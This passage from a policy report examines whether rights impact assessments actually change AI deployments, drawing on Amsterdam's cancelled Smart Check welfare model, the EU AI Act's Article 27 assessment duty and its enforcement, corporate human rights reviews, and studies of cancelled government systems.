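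This change addresses one of the main problems that both studies found, because the FRAIA is now written for an official who has to make a decision. But the official can still reject the team's advice, and the new version doesn't require anyone to publish the advice or the decision. Organisations also don't have to redo FRAIAs completed under the old version. Nobody has yet published evidence of how often the new instruction to stop has been followed.

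### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam started to design Smart Check in 2019 to make the first selection of welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers did this by looking for irregularities, and could pass an application to investigators, who could request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or, in some cases, visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that Smart Check would help it investigate fewer people and find more of the applications that contained errors. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

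The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid information that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic added to the score. Trouw describes the project as an attempt to avoid the secrecy and bias of earlier Dutch welfare algorithms.

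City officials had to choose a definition of fairness, since a model that satisfies one mathematical definition may fail another. They decided that people from different groups should run the same risk of being wrongly investigated. This is a sensible choice for a system whose main harm is investigating innocent people, but it doesn't settle whether the city should score applicants at all.

### The Participation Council's objections

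That was the main concern of the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others who advise the city. Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". The council considered scoring every applicant disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

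The council's comments changed the model. Developers reduced the number of characteristics it used and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. This counts as "modified" on the scale, and the change was at least partly due to the people most likely to be affected. But the city didn't accept the council's central demand. It carried on with the project, and the council stopped taking part.

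The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved Smart Check. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected to it in early 2023. He argued that no technical correction could make it legitimate to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past.

### Bias before and after the correction

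The city first tested the model for bias in May 2022. It compared how often Smart Check wrongly flagged people from different groups, and did the same for its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The journalists confirmed the main results for the model.

| Who selected the applications | Nationality | Gender | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often | Used for comparison |
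| First model, May 2022 | Non-Western applicants nearly twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged | No figure reported |
| Corrected model | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally likely to be wrongly flagged | No figure reported | 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests |
| Live trial, 2023 | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often | Flagged more people and was no better than caseworkers |

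The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't remove the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much the model learns from each past case. Cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors now counted for less, and similar cases involving Western applicants counted for more. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and errors.

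De Zwart warned that equal results for large groups could hide unfairness within them. The corrected model might treat migrants as a whole fairly but still disadvantage migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every combination would be hard because the groups soon become too small to give reliable results.

### The live trial

The trial ran from April to July 2023, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. City council members heard about the project only in March, after officials had worked on it for years.

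The model failed by both of the city's standards. It was meant to put fewer people under suspicion but flagged more, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch applicants and women. Lighthouse's own analysis found that people with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

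Nobody has fully explained the reversal. It may have happened because the model learned from people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the trial covered a broader group of applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since only some of the 1,600 applications would have been wrongly flagged. Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, acknowledged that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model did not discriminate.

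De Koning and his colleagues wanted about another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the trial. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that critics would have been right to attack him for it. The city estimates the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

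### What stopped Smart Check

Smart Check counts as "blocked or withdrawn", and the live trial's results best explain why. Until then, the city had responded to every problem by changing the model or carrying on. It kept going for 20 months after the Participation Council asked it to stop, and went ahead with the trial despite de Zwart's objections. The first bias test could have ended the project, but the correction seemed to work.

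The project team had seen the same results and wanted to continue, so the results alone don't explain the decision. Groot Wassink had the authority to overrule the team, and would have had to defend the model in public if it turned out to discriminate. The childcare benefits scandal had shown how much that could harm a politician. The earlier objections may also have influenced him, since the trial had produced the kind of discrimination that the Participation Council had feared, but he cited the bias when he explained his decision.

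There is no sign that the formal rights assessment stopped anything. Amsterdam was one of four public bodies that tried out the FRAIA in early 2021, before its official publication, so the city knew the method well. Its register entry for Smart Check lists a FRAIA, a DPIA and several other assessments. Parts of the entry describe the Smart Check trial as still to come, which suggests that the city had completed the FRAIA before the trial and found no reason to hold back. De Zwart also mentioned a human rights assessment among the tools the city used before continuing with what he called "fundamentally a bad idea".

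The register links to the DPIA but not to the FRAIA, so outsiders can't see what the team concluded. The team may have recommended the safeguards that the entry describes, such as training staff not to trust the model too much, or the close monitoring that later exposed the model's failures. If so, the FRAIA could have contributed indirectly to the cancellation. But the city used several assessments and an audit framework, and no public document connects any particular safeguard with the FRAIA. The FRAIA's own level is therefore "no change found".

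A better FRAIA might not have stopped Smart Check before the trial either. The city justified the model by claiming that it treated most groups more equally than caseworkers did and was better at choosing whom to investigate. A team that accepted those claims could reasonably have decided that the benefits outweighed the interference with applicants' rights. The trial showed that the claims were wrong. The register entry still contained them when the city last updated it in September 2025, nearly two years after the cancellation.

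By ending the project, Amsterdam also went back to a selection process that its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, thinks this avoids the problem. He has a point, because caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, and the city had made no comparable effort to correct them. But the trial gave the city no reason to think Smart Check would do better. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

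## What the EU AI Act requires, and whether it can stop a deployment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will make a rights assessment compulsory for many organisations that now do one voluntarily, as Dutch public bodies do with the FRAIA. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system, and then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a deployment, but other parts of the Act do, and officials who read a FRIA could find evidence in it for using that power.

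The duty doesn't apply yet, so there are no outcomes to rate on the five-level scale. The evidence is the legal text, which the EU changed in July 2026.

### Who must assess

The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of these public services.

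| Deployer and system | FRIA required? |
|---|---|
| A city that scores benefit applications | Yes |
| A private school that uses AI to decide admissions | Yes, if it provides a public service |
| A bank that scores applicants for loans | Yes |
| A health insurer that uses AI to set a customer's premium | Yes |
| A private manufacturer that ranks job applicants with Shortlist | No |
| A city that ranks job applicants with Shortlist | Yes |
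| A public utility that uses AI to run the water supply safely | No, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure |
| A public hospital that uses AI built into a medical device | No, because Article 27 covers listed uses, not regulated products |

So a town hall needs a FRIA for the same hiring program that a factory can use without one, although an applicant with a gap in their work history would suffer the same harm at both. The maker of Shortlist doesn't need a FRIA either, because it is a provider, though it has other duties under the Act.

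A provider can also take a system out of the high-risk category if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. The provider must document its reasoning, and the market surveillance authority can overrule it. But if the provider is wrong and nobody notices, its customers won't do FRIAs.

Few of the companies in the earlier cases would have needed a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Google and Microsoft mostly supplied systems for other organisations to use, and the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Ranking posts on a social network isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Amsterdam would have needed a FRIA to put Smart Check into regular use, because the list includes judging whether people qualify for public benefits.

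### When the duty starts

The original start date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed it by sixteen months in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Their main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules.

If a system was on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but those that banks and insurers use have no final deadline. A system counts as on the market from the date the provider supplied the first copy of that type and model. A bank that adopts a credit scoring model in 2029 would therefore apparently need no FRIA if the provider had sold an identical copy to someone else in 2026.

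In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) expects providers to rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date. The rule on existing systems gives them a good reason to do so. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, calls the amendment "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply" in *The AI Omnibus* (2026).

### The six elements for a city's benefits model

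Article 27 lists six things a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) must contain. Suppose an imaginary city, Norhaven, buys a model to score the 1,000 housing benefit applications it receives each month. Investigators look into the 50 with the highest scores, which delays payment to those applicants by up to six weeks.

| Element | Norhaven's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system | The model scores each application when it arrives. Investigators check the 50 highest scores each month, and caseworkers handle the rest as before. |
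| (b) How long and how often | Every working day for three years, from January 2028. |
| (c) The people and groups it is likely to affect | Applicants and their households, especially single parents, migrants and people with irregular earnings. |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | In the provider's tests, the model wrongly selected single parents 1.6 times as often as other applicants. A six-week delay could leave a family behind on its rent. |
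| (e) Human oversight, following the provider's instructions | The investigator sees the main reasons for each score and can close the case without contacting the applicant. |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the harm happens, including internal governance and complaints | A complaints officer replies within ten days and can order an emergency payment. The head of benefits receives a monthly report. |

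Norhaven has now done what Article 27 requires. It has also recorded that the model discriminates against single parents, but Article 27 does not prevent it from starting to use the model in January. Equality law might forbid this, but someone would have to enforce that law separately.

None of the six elements requires Norhaven to explain why it wants the model. The city doesn't have to find out how much fraud there is, or whether checking 50 applications at random would work nearly as well. The FRAIA does prompt public bodies to consider such alternatives. Element (f) is also weak, because it covers measures for when a risk "materialises". A complaints officer would qualify, but would help only families whose money is already late.

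Norhaven may not have to do all this work itself. In "similar cases", which the Act doesn't define, a deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the provider. Reusing an assessment is sensible if fifty towns use the same software in the same way, but riskier if it comes from a town with few single parents, since element (c) is supposed to describe the people in a specific place.

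The city must update its answers if it considers that any of them has changed. There is no fixed date for a review, so a city that doesn't check its answers will probably miss changes.

### Borrowing from a DPIA

Most deployers that need a FRIA will also need a DPIA, and published copies of Article 27 differ on how the two relate. Under the old paragraph 4, the FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met one of the FRIA obligations. Mishcon de Reya's page still has that wording. *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu prints the new wording followed by the old, as if both applied.

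The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, replaces the old sentence. In its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or copy parts of them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also shows the old sentence as deleted.

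The change mostly saves deployers from writing the same material twice. Norhaven still needs a FRIA that covers all six elements, and a DPIA can't replace the parts unrelated to personal data. The new wording may be clearer, since "complement" could have meant that the FRIA only had to cover what the DPIA had missed. But the change could make FRIAs more uneven. Dutch organisations did their privacy assessments well and their FRAIAs badly, so a deployer with similar habits might paste in a careful privacy section and cover everything else thinly.

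If Norhaven's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) finds that a high risk remains after mitigation, Norhaven must consult the data protection regulator. The same finding in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) doesn't itself trigger that duty, even if it was copied from the DPIA.

### The draft template

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, must write a standard questionnaire that deployers will fill in. The Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026, with contributions from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). An explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers need a fundamental rights impact assessment, when to do it and how it relates to the provider's duties.

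Anyone can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test it on one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, it will choose a mix of countries, uses, and types and sizes of organisation. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool.

The Commission says the draft template follows the structure of Article 27(1), which lists six elements. Whether to use the system at all is not one of them. The AI Office could and should still invite deployers to consider that question, because it would take them little time. It probably can't require them to justify their decision, since the template exists to help deployers meet their obligations "in a simplified manner" and can't create new ones.

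The trials will be the first chance to see what effect the form has in practice. They would be much more useful if the AI Office recorded whether any participant changed or dropped its plans afterwards, which the organisers of the Dutch FRAIA projects didn't do.

### Approval, proportionality, publication and a halt

Article 27 requires none of these four things, although parts of each appear elsewhere in the Act.

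| | In Article 27 | Elsewhere in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an outsider | No | Yes, for some police uses of facial recognition |
| A proportionality test | No | Yes, for live facial recognition by police |
| Publication | No | Most public authorities must register a summary of the FRIA |
| A halt if the risk is too great | No | The deployer must suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a risk |

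Norhaven must notify the market surveillance authority of its results, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer, and the authority has no duty to reply or to read the notice. The city must finish the assessment before it starts using the model and notify the authority "once" it has done so, but Article 27 sets no deadline for the notice. In exceptional cases, such as an urgent threat to public security, the Act lets an authority authorise a system that hasn't gone through the normal checks, and the deployer may then be exempt from sending the notice.

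The Act has stricter rules for live facial recognition. It bans police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. Even then, the deployment is illegal unless the police first complete a FRIA. A court or an independent administrative authority can also block the deployment, because it must agree that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the police can start first and ask for approval soon afterwards.

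Police who search recorded footage for a suspect also generally need permission from a court or authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If it is refused, they must stop the search immediately and delete the data. But the refusal applies only to that search, and the force can keep the system.

The publication rules are only slightly better. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. A journalist in Norhaven could look up the city's model and might learn about the problem with single parents, depending on how frankly the city summarised it. Police, migration and border authorities register in a section that the public can't see, and leave the summary out. Banks and insurers don't have to register as deployers, so their customers may never learn that a FRIA exists.

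### Who could still stop Norhaven's model

The provider is the first party that could stop a deployment. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. If the maker of Norhaven's model can't honestly conclude that they are, it is not allowed to put the model on the market. This is closer to a real decision than anything in Article 27. However, the provider makes the judgement itself, and for most listed uses no outside body has to check it before the sale. The provider also has to judge for customers in general, and may know nothing about rents in Norhaven.

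A simpler rule bars public authorities from using a system if they find that the provider hasn't registered it in the EU database. The rule is strict, but registration doesn't depend on whether the model is fair.

Norhaven itself might also have to stop using the system. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the authority. Under EU product law, "risk" here means only a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Norhaven could argue that a six-week delay is acceptable in order to catch fraud, but it would find that harder to argue after writing in its own FRIA that the model wrongly selects single parents more often. This is probably the most direct way for a FRIA to have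 consequences, but unfortunately it also gives deployers a reason to write a vague one.

Before the 2026 amendment, Article 77 let authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request any documentation that the Act requires. They now go through the market surveillance authority, which must hand over the material without undue delay and obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask a deployer directly. If the documents don't settle whether someone has broken the law, these authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

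An equality body could use this to find out whether Norhaven's model treats single parents worse. The body couldn't switch the model off under the AI Act, but it might be able to take the city to court under national law.

The market surveillance authority has the strongest powers. If it has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must order the company or public body responsible to fix it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall can include disabling a system that deployers are already using. The deadline is normally no more than 15 working days. If the company or public body doesn't take adequate action by then, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system in its country.

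Under Article 82, if a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system endangers fundamental rights, it can require measures to remove the danger even though the system complies with the Act.

On the five-level scale, such an order could lead to "blocked or withdrawn", "restricted" or "modified". The FRIA could give the authority a reason to investigate, but only if Norhaven describes the problem honestly, an official reads the notice among all the others, and the authority has the staff to evaluate a model. Complaints may well be a quicker route. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law, notes that people affected by a system can complain to the authority and obtain an explanation of some decisions about them.

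It is less clear what the authority can do if Norhaven doesn't write a FRIA. The evaluation covers all the obligations in the Act, which would seem to include Article 27. But it begins only when there is reason to suspect a risk, and a missing document doesn't by itself make a product dangerous. When an authority reports a ban to the rest of the EU, it must indicate whether the cause was one of four kinds of failure, such as a prohibited practice or a breach of the provider's technical requirements, and a missing FRIA isn't one of the four. Data protection law is clearer, because a missing DPIA is itself a ground for a halt.

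### The fines don't clearly cover Article 27

Most deployers that skip their FRIA do not appear to risk the AI Act's fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although commercial guides often warn that they could face it. Article 99(4) applies that fine to a list of provisions that includes the general duties of deployers in Article 26 and the transparency rules in Article 50, but not the FRIA requirement in Article 27. When lawmakers amended the list in July 2026, they added only some duties under Article 25 to share information between companies.

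A deployer that ignores Article 27 can still face a penalty. Each EU country must set penalties for any breach of the Act, and these may be fines, warnings or other measures, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA will depend on the country. Norhaven might not be fined, because each country also decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

There are two clearer exceptions. The first covers systems that the AI Office supervises directly, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms. For these, the Office can impose the larger fines for a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". But its powers cover deployers only if they also provide the system or belong to the provider's group, and the Act leaves many financial companies' systems to national authorities, so few organisations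 that need a FRIA are likely to fall under this rule. The second exception covers the EU's own institutions, which risk a fine of up to €750,000 for most breaches.

The duty to suspend a risky system is in Article 26, which is on the list of provisions that carry larger fines. A private hospital that found serious risks in its FRIA and kept using the system could therefore face a much larger fine than one that never wrote a FRIA. Legislators surely didn't intend to reward hospitals for skipping the assessment, but a cautious lawyer might notice that doing so risks a smaller fine.

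### How well prepared deployers are

Interviews reported by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in 2025 suggest that many organisations would struggle even with a form this short. The agency spoke to people in five countries who develop or use high-risk AI. They tended to think about data protection, and to some extent discrimination, but much less about other rights. Many had no systematic way of assessing the risks and relied heavily on human oversight to deal with them. Interviews can't show how common this is across Europe, but the findings fit what researchers found in the Netherlands, where public bodies had a detailed method and years of practice.

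The reliance on human oversight is a particular concern because element (e) lets a deployer describe its oversight without showing that it works. Norhaven's investigators can close a case whenever they like, but only records of their decisions would show whether they do so for a single parent with a high score.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) is one of several attempts to give deployers something better than a bare questionnaire. It sets out the main building blocks of a model template. The deployer first plans the assessment and describes the system and its setting. It then rates the likelihood and severity of the harm to each right separately, and finally chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates the risk that remains. Norhaven would have one rating for discrimination against single parents and another for the right to social assistance,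 so a good score on the second couldn't hide a serious problem with the first. Mantelero's model also treats prevention as part of the assessment, whereas the wording of element (f) concerns what happens after something has gone wrong.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, can also help. It divides an assessment into five phases and is written mainly for public authorities, though companies can use it too. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed extensively to its questionnaire. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the aim as meaningful governance instead of formal compliance.

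Deployers can follow either of these methods and copy the results into the official template, but the Act doesn't require them to. Those most likely to do so are presumably the ones that already took human rights seriously.

### Should the duty be stronger?

A light duty has several advantages. It will apply to small towns and schools as well as large banks, and many of these deployers have no human rights specialist. A short form that they complete themselves may do more good than a long one that they hand to a consultant. A heavier FRIA would also repeat some work, because the provider has already had to assess the system and the DPIA covers personal data. Deployers also know things that the provider can't, such as who lives in the city and how its caseworkers behave, and Article 27 at least makes them write this down.

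Requiring national authorities to approve every FRIA would create serious problems. These authorities started so late that lawmakers cited the delay as a reason to postpone the rules. Useful systems would wait in the same queue as dangerous ones, and officials under pressure might approve nearly all of them. An approved system could then be harder to challenge, because the deployer could point to the authority's decision.

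The main argument against the light version is that it lets a deployer describe a harm without deciding whether it is justified. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. It calls for people to take an active part in FRIAs and for effective transparency. The Act makes participation optional. Under recital 96, deployers "could involve" representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society groups "where appropriate", so Norhaven could complete its FRIA without speaking to any parents.

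CECU is right about participation and scope. The case for excluding private employers is especially weak, because the Act lists hiring as a sensitive use and most people work for private employers. But the most useful change would be to require each deployer to publish why it needs the system, which alternatives it considered and who decided that the benefits outweighed the harm. This would be a much smaller change than a system of approvals. Small towns could manage it, and deployers wouldn't have to wait in a queue for approval. It would also give equality bodies and journalists something specific to challenge.

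A deployer might still write a bad justification, and a published one may be blander than a private one. Defenders of a light duty mostly object that a heavier one would cause delay and duplication. Neither is a good reason to leave the question of whether to use the system out of the assessment.

### What EU law asks of the companies that sell AI

Article 27 applies to deployers, so it does little about a technology company that sells AI to a customer likely to misuse it. Another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, turns part of the UN Guiding Principles into binding law. It requires large companies to identify, prevent and end harm to human rights in their own operations, their subsidiaries and part of their business chain.

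The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026. It now covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. Google, Microsoft and Meta easily exceed the threshold for foreign companies. The directive's duties begin in July 2029.

However, the directive mainly covers suppliers. A company must check the businesses that help make its product and some that distribute, transport or store it, but not what customers do with the product after they buy it. For example, a cloud company might have to investigate working conditions at the factory that makes its servers, but not what a police force does with the AI that runs on them.

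## How to tell a review that affects decisions from a documentation exercise

Once Article 27 applies, European deployers will produce many more rights assessments, and equality bodies, journalists and investors will want to know which ones affected decisions. The documented cases suggest some signs to look for. The last column of the table rates the evidence that the assessment, rather than a regulator, a newspaper or routine engineering, caused the outcome.

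| Case | Timing | Who commissioned it | Left out | Who could say no | Published | Outcome level | Evidence that the assessment caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Celebrity Recognition | During development | Google | Accuracy data | Google | Four-page summary | Restricted | Moderate for the opt-out and customer approval, weak for the rest |
| Google, Project Nimbus | Before signing | Google | Unknown | Google | Nothing (leaks only) | No change found | Strong evidence that Google didn't follow it |
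| Microsoft, US police and immigration | Years after sales began | Microsoft, under shareholder pressure | Military customers, individual contracts | Microsoft | Full report | No change found | None |
| Microsoft, Israeli ministry | Years after sales began | Microsoft, after press reports | Customers' content | Microsoft | Short statements of findings | Restricted | Weak; the press prompted the investigation |
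| Meta, Myanmar | Years after launch | Meta | How well policies worked in practice | Meta | Full report | Modified | Weak |
| Meta, India | Years after launch | Meta | Accusations of biased moderation | Meta | Meta's own summary | No change found | None |
| Meta, Israel and Palestine | Years after launch | Meta | Nothing major, but "rapid" | Meta | Findings and progress reports | Modified | Moderate |
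| Microsoft, generative AI | After many launches | Microsoft | Unknown | Microsoft | Executive summary | Promised only | None |
| Google, Bard | Missing days before the planned EU launch | Google, as the law required | Unknown | Google, Irish regulator | Nothing | Restricted, then modified | Strong for the missing DPIA, weak for its contents |
| Snap, My AI | Three days before launch, then revised | Snap, as the law required | Advertising to teenagers, at first | Snap, UK regulator | Regulator's account | Modified | Weak; the regulator's objections mattered more |
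| TikTok Lite rewards | Missing at launch | Nobody, though the law required it | The whole programme | TikTok, European Commission | Nothing | Blocked or withdrawn | Strong for the missing report |
| Grok on X | No sign of one before launch | Nobody, as far as is known | Grok, in X's annual assessments | X, European Commission | X's annual assessments | Restricted | None |
| Fifteen Dutch algorithms | Mostly after development | Public bodies, with ministry funding | A final verdict | The public bodies | A study of the process | No change found | None |
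| Amsterdam, Smart Check | Apparently before the live trial | Amsterdam | Unknown | A senior city politician | Register entry only | Blocked or withdrawn | None for the FRAIA, strong for the trial |

Two products were "blocked or withdrawn", neither because of an impact assessment's findings. BSR's studies of Celebrity Recognition and of Meta in Israel and Palestine are the strongest candidates for having changed a product. We can't conclude much from fourteen cases, especially when several are known only because something went wrong, but we can rule out some popular ideas.

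### Which signs fit the cases

The timing of an assessment probably affects how much changes more than whether anything changes. Celebrity Recognition supports the usual advice to do the assessment before launch or signature. But BSR also advised Google before it signed the Nimbus contract, and Amsterdam apparently finished its FRAIA before the Smart Check trial. Both projects went ahead. BSR's study of Meta in Israel and Palestine came years after launch and still led to changes, though none of the late HRIAs ended a product.

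Late assessments are common in other fields too. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, cites a 2009 comparison in which officials in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to be late in starting regulatory impact assessments, which examine the likely effects of a new rule. It also cites a 2020 OECD finding that Dutch officials filled in their template so late that they had little room to consider alternatives. The review concludes that governments often do impact assessments minimally and don't achieve what they intended, though it notes that much of this evidence comes from the more critical academic journals.

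A review's scope is a better guide than its timing to whether it affects decisions. Microsoft's study of its police business and Meta's study of India both left out a subject that critics had specifically raised. Leaving out the contested use makes a review very unlikely to change what gets deployed, although covering it doesn't guarantee a change, as the Nimbus case shows. Readers can also check the scope in a few minutes, without knowing what happened afterwards.

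A company can go further and not assess a controversial business at all. The Canadian investor group SHARE has repeatedly asked Google's parent, Alphabet, for an independent, published HRIA of its AI-driven targeted advertising. SHARE's *The investor case for human rights due diligence* puts Alphabet's 2023 advertising revenue at more than $237 billion, over three quarters of its total revenue. Google did have Celebrity Recognition assessed, but that was a tiny business by comparison.

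The proposals asking Alphabet for an assessment won nearly half the votes of independent shareholders in 2023 and 2024, according to Proxy Preview's *Alphabet's AI-Driven Target Ads Pose Human Rights Risks*, an article by an employee of SHARE, which filed them. "Independent" presumably leaves out the founders, who control most of the votes. Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services both recommended voting in favour. More than 30 investors, who together manage over $1.5 trillion, also wrote to Alphabet asking for one. Alphabet still hadn't agreed when SHARE filed the proposal for the third year running. It may have studied the subject privately, but investors have no way of knowing.

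Specific recommendations help outsiders check what a company did in response, even if it did nothing. BSR's advice to keep Google's AI tools from the Israeli military was very specific, and Google ignored it. Most of Foley Hoag's advice to Microsoft was about what the company "should consider", so Microsoft could follow it without changing any contracts.

Somebody had the power to refuse in every case, so it is more useful to ask what that person would have lost by saying yes. Thomas Kurian, who was to approve Nimbus, ran the business that would earn the money from it. Rutger Groot Wassink, who cancelled Smart Check, would have had to defend a discriminatory model in public, and the Irish regulator had no revenue at stake in Bard. Microsoft cut off some services to a paying customer only after The Guardian had made it embarrassing to continue. Of all the signs, what the decision-maker stood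 to lose fits the stronger outcomes best. Grok is an exception so far, because the European Commission has the power to act and nothing to gain from X's sales, but hasn't ordered a change.

Consulting the people affected seems to improve a product more often than it stops one. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to remove some of the characteristics that Smart Check used, but not to abandon Smart Check. There is little evidence that BSR's consultations in Myanmar changed Facebook's products.

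Progress reports are useful, but a company that writes its own can judge its progress too generously, as Meta did when it marked its work on the Hebrew classifier "Complete". An outside body that can demand documents is much harder to satisfy. Without that power, the UK regulator would probably not have seen how Snap first rated the risk to teenagers.

Someone with a few minutes to judge an assessment should therefore check its scope, then find out who could have refused approval and what they stood to lose by giving it.

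### Why governments cancel automated systems

Researchers have also studied cancelled systems to find out what made organisations stop. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly in 2020. They found 61 cases, studied 12 of them in depth and interviewed 23 people. Most of the systems were paused or cancelled for more than one reason.

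| Factor in the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
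| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

Impact assessments aren't on the list. Some may be counted under other categories, because an official who worried about bias could have learned about it from an assessment. The search method also favoured systems that had already attracted attention. Of the 61 systems, 31 were in use when the government stopped them and only three were still in development. A team that dropped an idea after a bad assessment would be hard to find this way. The study is therefore decent evidence about what stops systems that people already know about, but poor evidence about what stops less visible ones.

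One of the in-depth cases comes close to a successful assessment. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent outsiders to review PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, during a trial. Their review informed the state's decision not to adopt the system. As with Smart Check, the reviewers examined a trial instead of a plan.

In a more recent case from San José, California, we can compare an assessment with press coverage of the same system. The city had mounted cameras on a vehicle and was testing whether software could spot potholes, illegal dumping, tents, and vehicles that people were living in. Data & Society, a research institute, was helping the city's privacy office assess the project with local community groups. Many residents feared the city would use the software to penalise homeless people.

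The Guardian then ran a front-page story on the pilot while the assessment was still under way. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes how the city afterwards dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from the pilot and concentrated on road safety, which counts as "restricted" on the five-level scale. Young and Kneese belong to the institute that ran the assessment, but they acknowledge that the article did more than their own work to make the city respond, although both raised many of the same concerns. Their account is more believable because it gives a newspaper more credit than their own institute.

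The assessment did well on most of the usual tests. It came before any wider rollout, covered the contested use and involved residents. But the assessors could not communicate directly with the city's leaders, and hardly anyone outside knew about their work. The assessment still had some influence, because when the newspaper made the city change the project, the city shifted its focus to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

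### What happened under the Canadian and American rules

Canada has required federal departments to assess automated decision systems since April 2019, so it should have the longest record of results. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before putting a system into production. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems.

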